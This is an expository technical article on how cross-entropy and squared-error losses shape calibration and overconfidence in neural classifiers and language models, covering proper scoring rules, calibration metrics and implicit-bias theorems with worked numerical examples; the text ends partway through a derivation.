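# How the choice of loss function shapes calibration and overconfidence

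## Loss functions, confidence and calibration

A loss function compares a model's output with the correct answer and returns one number, which is small when the output is good. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of this number over many examples. Engineers mostly judge the result by accuracy, the share of answers that are right. The loss function also affects how sure the model is of its answers, and a model can be very sure without being right very often. Research on this subject mostly concerns squared error, which is familiar from fitting a line to data, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks that sort inputs into categories and for the language models behind chatbots.

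### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes. A language model is also a classifier, and it chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a model that classifies a tiny picture as a cat, a chicken or a dog. The model uses the pixels and its weights (its adjustable numbers) to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Suppose the logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Chicken has the highest score, but the logits are not probabilities, because they add up to 3.5 instead of 1 and logits can also be negative.

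The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by their sum. In the example, the powers are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, so the probabilities are 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. The model answers "chicken" with 69% confidence.

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while the probabilities also depend on the gaps between them. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable. Doubling all three logits leaves chicken as the answer but raises its probability from 0.69 to 0.90. Confidence can therefore change without affecting accuracy. Temperature scaling, a common correction applied after training, adjusts confidence this way by dividing every logit by the same number.

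### The two losses and their gradients

Cross-entropy, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −ln 0.10, or 2.30, about six times as much.

Squared error is the squared difference between an output and its target. When the output is a probability and the outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, squared error has a name of its own, the Brier score. A forecast of 0.69 for chicken has a Brier score of 0.096 if the animal is a chicken and 0.476 if it is not. (Some authors add up the squared differences over all classes. With two classes that doubles the score and changes nothing else.)

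Training lowers the loss using its gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change if each adjustable number went up a little. The training program moves every number a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, takes the next batch of examples, and repeats. For cross-entropy with softmax, the gradient on each logit is the predicted probability minus the outcome. For the chicken picture, it is 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. One step therefore raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, but it never reaches zero at finite logits.

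With two classes, the gradient of the Brier score with respect to the logit is 2(p − y) × p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability and y is the outcome. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, so the model learns very little from its most confident mistakes. If it gives the right answer a probability of 1%, the gradient has size 0.02 under the Brier score, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy.

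### Why neither loss rewards exaggeration

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Under either the Brier score or the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.8 can't expect a better score by claiming 0.99. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. They cite work by Good from 1952 for the strict propriety of the logarithmic score.

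For a yes-or-no event, let p be the true probability and q the forecast. The expected squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p, so the expected squared error is lowest there. The expected log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the minimum is also at q = p.

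Here is what different forecasts cost, on average, for an event whose true probability is 0.8:

| Forecast | Expected log loss | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.196 |
| 0.999 | 1.382 | 0.200 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.200 |

When an event has an 80% chance of happening, forecasting 0.99 instead of 0.8 raises the expected log loss by 86% and the expected squared error by 23%. The difference comes almost entirely from the one time in five that the event does not happen, when a forecast of 0.99 gives a log loss of 4.61 and a squared error of 0.98. Log loss has no upper bound, whereas squared error on a probability cannot exceed 1.

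Brier score and log loss can rank real forecasts differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of a method from Trinity College Dublin. On log loss, the Dublin method scored 0.587 and the Korean agency scored infinity, because on at least one day the agency gave zero probability to what then occurred, and a single such day makes the average infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable that the logarithmic rule treats a false zero as "an unforgivable sin". Others may think the penalty is fair because the forecaster ruled out something that happened.

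Two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the difference may remain even with unlimited data. They add that with limited data, fitting a model with different proper rules leads to different solutions. Every real network is an imperfect forecaster fitted to limited data, so knowing that two losses are both proper isn't enough to tell which produces more trustworthy confidence.

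The Brier score, which is squared error applied to probabilities, is a strictly proper scoring rule. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It states in a footnote that mean squared error "is not a proper scoring rule", and it reports systematic underconfidence in networks trained with it. But many classification experiments apply squared error to a network's raw outputs, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and then convert those outputs to probabilities using a rule called a read-out. If the read-out is softmax and there are ten classes, a network that hits its targets perfectly gets a top probability of e / (e + 9), or 23%, on answers that are always right, although the same outputs would be exactly correct if treated directly as probabilities. That would account for the underconfidence.

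### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 and gets about 80 of them right. A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its accuracy is higher. When there are many classes, researchers usually check only the probability of the class the model picked. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes this as a slightly weaker but more practical condition than requiring the probability of every class to be calibrated.

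The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, often ten, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 600 of them its confidence averages 95% and it gets 85% right; on the other 400 its confidence averages 60% and it gets 65% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model's overall confidence is 81% and its overall accuracy is 77%, a gap of only 0.04, because underconfidence in one group partly cancels overconfidence in the other. ECE counts both gaps but does not show their direction. It also varies with the choice of groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026),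 in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rarely justify that choice.

A model can have a perfect ECE and still report useless confidence scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) makes the same point with two weather forecasters. Forecaster A announces a 50% chance of rain every day, while forecaster B announces either 0% or 100% and is always right. If it rains on half the days, both are calibrated, but only B's forecasts help people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

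A lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and a constant forecast scores 0.5 if ties count as half. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so inflating them all without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged but can make calibration much worse.

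*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected value of any proper loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the model's probabilities. Under the Brier score, a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero and a refinement error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it always reported 0.9 with the same accuracy, its refinement error would still be 0.21, but its calibration error would be (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.25. The total alone can't be used to tell whether the model needs better probabilities or better knowledge.

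### Two kinds of confidence in a language model

Confidence has a fairly clear definition for an image classifier, the top softmax probability, but at least two possible definitions for a language model.

A language model's answer probability is the probability it assigns to an answer. A researcher can compute it by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, usually adjusting so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. A researcher can also estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer recurs. The model's stated confidence is whatever it writes about its own certainty, such as "I am 80% sure", and is the only one of the two that ordinary users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the two are not interchangeable and that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

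The loss function affects a language model's answer probabilities and its stated confidence differently. When the model learns to predict text, cross-entropy scores the probability of each token, so it acts on answer probabilities directly. A stated "80%" is also a few tokens, which cross-entropy compares with whatever the training text contained at that point. No term in the loss measures whether four in five such answers are right.

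In some measurements, but not all, stated confidence is less well calibrated than answer probability. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports results for seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages and in English. In the African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for answer probability, but in English the two errors were about equal. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from each of three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence clustered at the same few high values even when the answer was wrong.

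A weakness of answer probability is that it depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, held each answer fixed, and changed only the preceding text. The average answer probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a guess and a probability. Models looked underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. The ranking of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. A claim that a language model is overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of confidence and how it was measured.

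Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### The puzzle

Cross-entropy gives a loss of 4.61 for a mistake made at 99% confidence, compared with 0.98 for squared error, but models trained with it can still be overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. *Improving calibration by relating focal loss, temperature scaling, and properness* (2024), an AIhub article by a researcher in the field, describes a general pattern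 in which models trained with cross-entropy or the Brier score are well calibrated on their training data but often overconfident on new data. Morosini and colleagues saw an extreme case in a small image network trained with Muon, a recent optimizer. Its ECE was close to zero on the training images, but it was severely overconfident on test images.

The pattern has exceptions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that some families of image networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated. According to Berta and colleagues, models that pass once over a very large dataset are often well calibrated, but miscalibration remains common when training repeats the same data many times, as it usually does when engineers adapt a trained model to a specialized task. Both kinds of training use the same loss function, so its formula alone cannot explain the difference.

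The penalty for confident mistakes applies only to mistakes in the training data. The margin of an example is the lead of the correct class's logit over its nearest rival, and it is positive whenever the model is right. With two classes, cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which keeps falling however large the margin grows. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, no mistakes are left to penalize, and the network can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 on a correct answer cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, and moving on to 0.999 cuts it to 0.001. Guo and colleagues gave this as part of their explanation of overconfidence, and *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) likewise attributes overconfidence to a loss that keeps pushing probabilities toward the extremes after the training error has reached zero. A network can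 keep raising its confidence simply by enlarging its weights, without limit. The Brier score also reaches zero only at a probability of 1, so its penalty for confident mistakes doesn't restrain confidence either once the training mistakes are gone.

In an example from AIhub, ten training cases have identical features, but eight are positive and two are negative. No model can tell them apart, so the best prediction under either loss is 0.8 for all ten, which gives an average log loss of 0.500. If the cases are instead photographs that differ in some irrelevant background detail, a large network can use those details to learn each label separately. It can predict nearly 1 for the eight positives and nearly 0 for the two negatives, bringing its average loss close to zero. Its training loss then no longer reflects that one case in five is negative. The network may well predict 0.99 for an eleventh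 photograph of the same kind, when the right forecast is 0.8. Its expected log loss on that photograph is 0.929, but the photograph is not in the training set, so it contributes no gradient to correct the prediction.

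## Theory of how each loss treats data it can fit perfectly

A large network can usually fit its training labels perfectly in many ways. These solutions can give different answers, and different confidence, on new data. Gradient descent, which reduces the loss in small steps, heads toward a particular solution. Researchers call this preference the implicit bias of the training method because it does not come from any term added to the loss function. Logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, and squared error lead to different implicit biases, and theorists have worked out both exactly for linear models.

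### One weight and one training example

Suppose a model has a single weight w and outputs w times its input. Its training set has one example, with input 1 and label +1. The other class has label −1. The logistic loss on this example is ln(1 + e^(−w)), and its slope with respect to w is −1/(1 + e^w). The model's probability for class +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

Theorists often replace the small steps of training with a continuous motion, called gradient flow, in which the weight moves at a speed equal to minus the slope. Time t then stands for the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Here dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w), so (1 + e^w) dw = dt, and starting from w = 0 gives

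w + e^w = t + 1.

Once w is large, e^w is much larger than w, so w is close to ln t. Training 100 times longer adds only about 4.6 to the weight.

With squared error, the loss is (w − 1)², the speed is 2(1 − w), and the solution is w = 1 − e^(−2t). The weight quickly converges to 1 and doesn't grow past it, since an output of 2 would have the same loss as an output of 0.

| Training time t | w, logistic loss | Confidence, logistic loss | w, squared error |
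|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.609 | 0.865 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 1.000 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.999999 | 1.000 |

### Logistic loss and the maximum margin

A model's weights form a vector, which has a direction and a size. The size, called the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a linear classifier, the direction determines which class each input gets, and the norm affects only the confidence.

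Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what happens to both when gradient descent minimizes logistic loss on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier gets entirely right. The weights at time t are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + r(t),

where r(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. It defines the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. (An older method, the support vector machine, computes this boundary directly.) The norm therefore goes to infinity at roughly the logarithm of training time, and the direction approaches that of ŵ from any starting point.

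The reason is that once the model is confident, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−margin). An example with a margin of 5 then counts about 148 times as much as an equally large one with a margin of 10. If the weights double, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually, only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine the direction of the weights.

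The training loss shrinks like 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks only like 1/ln t. Soudry and colleagues therefore see a reason to keep training after the training error reaches zero, because the boundary may still be improving. But if the maximum-margin boundary puts a held-out example on the wrong side, the model assigns ever higher probability to the wrong class, and the loss on that example grows in proportion to ln t. The average held-out loss then rises without limit, even if the error rate is falling. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its validation error fell from 12.4% at epoch 50 to 8.9% at epoch 4,000, while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They argue that such a rise reflects a growing norm and not a worse model, and they advise engineers to watch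 the error rate instead. That is sound advice for anyone who needs only the predicted class, but the model did get worse for anyone who needs the probabilities.

Other losses that keep falling as the margin grows also drive the norm to infinity when training succeeds. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that reaching the maximum-margin direction also requires the loss to fall faster than any power of the margin, as logistic loss does; with slower tails, the direction can differ. They also showed that the direction converges much faster if the step size grows as the gradient shrinks. In the one-weight example, such steps would make w rise at a constant rate instead of logarithmically, so confidence would approach 1 much sooner.

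### Squared error and the nearest exact fit

Suppose a linear model has two weights and must give the output 1 on the input (1, 1). Infinitely many weights fit this exactly, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4), so the problem is underdetermined. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so gradient descent from (0, 0) can move only along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). It stops at (0.5, 0.5), the exact fit with the smallest norm. The same holds for any underdetermined least-squares problem when training starts from zero.

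Vardi's (2022) survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, gives the more general rule that gradient flow ends at the exact fit closest to the starting point. Starting from weights of (2, 0), it would end at (1.5, −0.5). On a new input (1, 0), that model outputs 1.5, whereas the model trained from zero outputs 0.5. The starting weights permanently affect the model under squared error, but under logistic loss their effect on the weights' direction fades as the norm grows.

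Squared error also penalizes outputs above the target, which can change the boundary. Suppose the training inputs (1, 0) and (3, 1) both have the label +1, and the boundary must pass through the origin. The maximum-margin weights (1, 0) give outputs of 1 and 3, and the nearest training point is at distance 1 from the boundary. Squared error penalizes the output of 3 because the target is 1. The only weights that fit both labels exactly are (1, −2), which put both points 0.45 from the boundary. On the new input (1, 1), the logistic classifier eventually predicts +1, while the squared-error classifier predicts −1.

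### Why a finite norm does not prevent overconfidence

The weights stop growing under squared error, but whether this protects against overconfidence depends on the read-out, the rule that converts outputs into probabilities. If a label is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the label's average, 2p − 1. The matching read-out therefore turns an output f into the probability (f + 1)/2, as Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) do in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*. With this read-out, an output of 1 already means certainty.

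With this read-out, the one-weight model trained with squared error has a confidence of 0.999999999 at t = 10, while the model trained with logistic loss has reached only 0.898. If an engineer instead passed the squared-error model's output through the logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−w)), its confidence would stay at 0.731, even though the weight w would be the same.

The ten photographs from the previous section, eight positive and two negative, show what this means for new data. Suppose each photograph has two features, both with value 1: one shared by all ten photographs and one background feature of its own. A linear model then has eleven weights. Trained with squared error from zero, it ends with a weight of 6/11, or 0.545, on the shared feature. The background weights are 0.455 for each positive photograph and −1.545 for each negative one. All ten outputs are exactly +1 or −1, so the model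 gives every training photograph's label with full confidence.

An eleventh photograph with a new background gets an output of 0.545, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77. This is close to the true value of 0.8, but partly by luck. If the background features had the value 3 instead of 1, the shared weight would be smaller and the probability would be 0.66. If the eleventh photograph had the same background as one of the training photographs, the output would be +1 or −1, which corresponds to a probability of 1 or 0.

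For these ten photographs, the maximum-margin solution has the same eleven weights. Logistic loss therefore leads to the same direction and boundary, and so to the same predicted classes, but the weights keep growing. The output on an eleventh photograph with a new background is close to 0.545 ln t + 0.65 (with the loss summed over the ten photographs). The model's confidence is about 0.96 at t = 100 and 0.997 at t = 10,000, and it approaches 1 with further training. In this case, the growing weights make the logistic model overconfident.

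High confidence is a fault here only because the labels are partly random. If each photograph fully determined its label, certainty about a correct answer would be justified.

### Deep networks

The theorems above don't apply directly to deep networks, because a deep network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the logistic result to networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. Many standard networks have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added inside a layer), with L equal to the number of layers.

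Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, the loss goes to zero and the norm of the weights goes to infinity in proportion to (ln t)^(1/L), where t is training time and L is the number of layers. In a five-layer network, the norm grows very slowly, like the fifth root of ln t, but the outputs scale with the fifth power of the norm, so they still grow like ln t. Adding layers therefore slows the growth of the norm without slowing the growth of confidence in the same way.

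They also track the normalized margin, which is the smallest margin in the training set divided by the norm of the weights raised to the power L. A smoothed version of it never decreases. The direction of the weights tends toward a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are necessary for the largest possible margin. This guarantee is weaker than the one for linear models, because such a point need not have the largest margin. Vardi notes that it may not even have the largest margin among nearby points.

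Lyu and Li trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and raised the step size as the loss fell. After 9,000 epochs the training loss was below 10^(−800), far lower than ordinary training reaches. The network's probability for each correct digit therefore differed from 1 by less than 10^(−800).

For squared error, Hu and colleagues proved a margin theorem of a different kind. It covers a very wide network with one hidden layer and two classes that always lie at least a fixed distance apart. With high probability, the trained network classifies every new input correctly, and its boundary stays at least some constant distance from every possible input of either class. The constant is positive, but the theorem does not make it the largest possible margin. It also concerns distances between inputs, whereas Lyu and Li measure the margin relative to the size of the weights, so the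 two results do not show which loss leaves more room around the data. (Hu and colleagues have a separate theorem on calibration for classes that overlap.)

The proof depends on the network being so wide that its weights barely move during training, which is known as lazy training. The network then behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. In the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) cautions that such theorems may explain why training converges without explaining how networks learn features. Hu and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold more widely because they attribute them to squared error itself, but this is a conjecture that the theorem can't confirm or rule out.

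### Do the losses differ only in scale?

The two solutions match for the ten photographs, which is an instance of a general result. In *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) studied linear models with many more features than training examples and proved that, with enough features, every training point becomes a support vector with high probability. The maximum-margin solution then outputs exactly +1 or −1 for every example, so it is also the minimum-norm exact fit. Gradient descent on logistic loss and on squared error therefore leads to the same classifier.

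For n examples with independent, equally strong random features, more than 10n ln n + n − 1 features are enough for the two solutions to coincide. With 100 examples, that means about 4,700 features, and the result then holds with a probability of at least 98%. In simulations, Muthukumar and colleagues saw the solutions coincide under milder conditions than their theorem requires. In my example with the inputs (1, 0) and (3, 1), which has only two features, the losses choose different boundaries.

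Losses that lead to the same boundary can still lead to outputs of different sizes. Muthukumar and colleagues also found settings in which minimum-norm fits classify new inputs almost perfectly but fail to predict numerical values, mainly because training shrinks the weight on the true signal. Confidence depends on the size of the output, so such a model can be accurate and still give poor probabilities.

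In deep networks, different losses also lead to a similar arrangement of features, called neural collapse. Features are the numbers that the earlier layers of a classifier compute from the input and pass to the last layer. Late in training, the features of all training examples in a class move toward a single point. The points for different classes end up equally far apart, and the weights of the last layer line up with them. Researchers first observed this with cross-entropy and later with squared error.

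*Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to two variants of cross-entropy. Focal loss puts less weight on examples the network already gets right, and label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The proof assumes that training can place the features anywhere, with a penalty on their size. Under these assumptions, every best solution for each loss shows neural collapse, as earlier work had shown for squared error. The solutions differ only by a rotation and a scale. In experiments on CIFAR-10, wide networks trained for 800 epochs had almost the same test accuracy under cross-entropy, its two variants and squared error. The differences were larger with narrower networks and with shorter training.

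Zhou and colleagues compared accuracy, not calibration, and set aside the scale of the logits, which calibration depends on. In their squared-error runs, the target was 15 instead of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A ten-class network that hits these targets has a softmax confidence of 99.9997%, compared with 23% for a target of 1. With squared error, the engineer sets the scale by choosing the targets, whereas with cross-entropy it depends on how long training lasts and what limits the growth of the weights.

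If the losses differed only in scale, temperature scaling would remove the difference, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. Neural collapse describes training data, and Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which the features of test data did not collapse. *Regression as Classification* offers theoretical evidence that the losses can also lead to different features. It compares small networks that predict a number using squared error with networks that treat the same task as classification using cross-entropy. On one-dimensional data, the two formulations can favor very different features. The comparison changes the form of the task as well as the loss, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss. Saying that the losses differ mainly in scale is fairly accurate for very large models trained for a long time, at least on their training data, but inaccurate for small models.

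### Where the theorems stop applying

Real training stops after a finite number of steps. According to Vardi, the number of steps needed to bring a linear classifier's direction within a distance d of the maximum-margin direction is generally exponential in 1/d. Vardi also describes work on a simple type of deep linear network in which the starting weights still influenced the result when the loss had fallen to 10^(−10), although they have no influence in the infinite-time limit. Confidence, however, rises early. In the one-weight model it passes 0.99 soon after t = 100, when a direction that converges like 1/ln t would still be far from its limit.

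Engineers also commonly use weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, which stops them from growing without limit. If the penalty in the one-weight example is 0.005w², the weight under logistic loss stops at 3.36, which gives a confidence of 0.966. Under squared error it stops at 0.995, which gives a confidence of 0.998. With this penalty, logistic loss gives the less confident model, even though its weight would grow without limit otherwise. Other methods penalize the logits directly.

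The maximum-margin direction is specific to gradient descent and its close relatives. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, for two million epochs on a small two-dimensional dataset. It classified every point correctly but, unlike gradient descent, did not approach the maximum-margin separator. But any optimizer that drives logistic loss toward zero on separable data must also drive the norm toward infinity, because no finite weights bring the loss to zero. As of 2022, Vardi considered the implicit bias of non-homogeneous deep networks, including the widely used ResNets, poorly understood.

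Unlike a labeled photograph, a text context can have several correct continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which might precede "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" but not "run". No model can predict every next token in such data with certainty, so the training loss can't reach zero. Its lower limit is the entropy of the data, which is the average log loss of a model whose predicted probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the training text.

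Thrampoulidis analyzed a linear model that receives a fixed list of numbers for each context and learns only the final layer. If the lists are not redundant and are longer than the number of distinct contexts, gradient descent brings the loss down to its lower limit. The weights then have two parts. One stays finite and sets the logit gaps between tokens that followed a context in the data. If "doctor" came next eight times out of ten and "lawyer" twice, the gap settles at ln 4, or 1.39, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The other grows without bound and pushes the probability of every token that never followed the context toward zero.

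Cross-entropy therefore recovers the right frequencies when a context recurs often enough, which the ten photographs did not allow because their backgrounds were distinct. It still makes the model extremely confident that unseen continuations are impossible, even if they are only rare. If every context has only one continuation in the training data, the analysis reduces to ordinary classification, and all the logit gaps grow without limit. Thrampoulidis considers this case unlikely for language modeling in general. A small fine-tuning set comes much closer to it when each question has a single answer and the model sees each pair many times.

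## Theory of when minimizing a loss gives calibrated probabilities

When labels are partly random, the right confidence is below 1, and a loss function is useful for estimating probabilities only if minimizing it recovers that value. Suppose cases with the same features are positive with probability η and negative otherwise. With unlimited data and a model that can produce any output, minimizing either squared error or cross-entropy recovers η exactly. Theorists disagree about what happens when the data or the model is limited.

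### The best output under each loss

With labels of +1 and −1, the best output f under squared error is the average label, 2η − 1. Expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals η. Under logistic loss, the best output therefore satisfies 1/(1 + e^(−f)) = η, which gives f = ln(η/(1 − η)), the logarithm of the odds.

| True probability η | Best output, squared error | Best output, logistic loss |
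|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.386 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2.944 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.595 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.907 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

For η = 0.8, the read-out (f + 1)/2 turns 0.6 into 0.8, and the logistic formula turns 1.386 into 0.8. Not every loss lets us recover η from the output. Hu and colleagues point out that under hinge loss, which support vector machines use, the best output is +1 or −1, depending on which class is more likely. A case with η = 0.51 then gets the same output as one with η = 0.99, so no read-out can distinguish them.

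### Hu and colleagues' theorem for squared error

Hu and colleagues proved that the same kind of very wide network as in their margin theorem can approach the best output under squared error. Gradient descent trains it with a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. The labels are noisy, and η varies smoothly with the input. With n training examples and d input dimensions, the largest error in the estimated probability at any input shrinks at least as fast as

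n^(−1/(4d − 2)),

up to a constant factor.

The theorem therefore guarantees correct probabilities in the limit, but the guaranteed rate is extremely slow unless d is tiny. With two input dimensions, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the bound takes 2^6, or 64, times as much data. With ten dimensions, the exponent is −1/38, and halving the bound takes 2^38, or about 275 billion, times as much. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and for inputs of that size the theorem gives no useful guarantee for any dataset that could exist.

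Real networks may do much better than the bound. The bound also limits how far the estimated probabilities are from η, which Hu and colleagues call calibration error but which is a stricter measure. If every estimated probability is within 0.05 of η, the calibration error is at most 0.05, but the converse is false. A model that always forecasts the overall share of positives is perfectly calibrated, yet its forecast can be far from η on most inputs. So even if recovering η everywhere takes a lot of data, good calibration may take much less.

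The linear read-out also has a small practical drawback. A squared-error network can output values outside the range −1 to 1, and an output of 1.2 would correspond to a probability of 1.1. Softmax and the logistic formula always give probabilities between 0 and 1.

Hu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy has no comparable guarantee. Engineers usually limit a network's complexity, which keeps its logits below some cap C and its confidence at or below e^C/(1 + e^C). A cap of 5 limits confidence to 0.993. If the true probability is 0.999, the network would need a logit of 6.9, so it would underestimate the probability however much data it was trained on. A network trained with squared error only needs outputs between −1 and 1, so the same cap does not affect it.

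This argument is valid for a fixed cap, but it doesn't explain the usual complaint about cross-entropy, which is overconfidence. It implies slight underconfidence on nearly certain cases. A network can be far too confident without coming near a cap of 5. If the true probability is 0.8, a logit of 3 gives a confidence of 0.953. The cap does no harm when η stays between 0.007 and 0.993, and the underconfidence disappears if engineers let the cap rise as they collect more data.

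### Overconfidence without memorization

The previous section traced overconfidence under logistic loss to weights that grow without limit on separable data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) showed in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a milder form appears even when the model cannot memorize the training data. They studied logistic regression, the linear model trained with logistic loss, under seemingly ideal conditions. The inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution, a logistic model with true weights w* generates the labels, and there are many more examples than weights. The fitted weights ŵ are then finite, and the model has exactly the right form.

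A model's overconfidence at a forecast p is p minus the fraction of labels that are positive when the model forecasts p. As the number of training examples n and the number of weights d grow together with a fixed, small ratio d/n, this difference converges to a positive value for every p between 0.5 and 1. That value is roughly a constant times d/n, so ten times more data for the same number of weights makes the overconfidence about ten times smaller but does not eliminate it.

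Their proof starts from an exact formula. If θ is the angle between ŵ and w*, σ is the logistic function, and Z is a standard normal random number, the gap at forecast p is

p − E[σ(m × logit(p) + s × Z)], with m = ‖w*‖ cos θ / ‖ŵ‖ and s = ‖w*‖ sin θ.

Here ‖·‖ is the norm, E is the average over Z, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the model output that produced the forecast p. The expression inside σ is the true logit given the model's inputs. It equals the model's logit multiplied by m, plus random variation from the directions the model got wrong.

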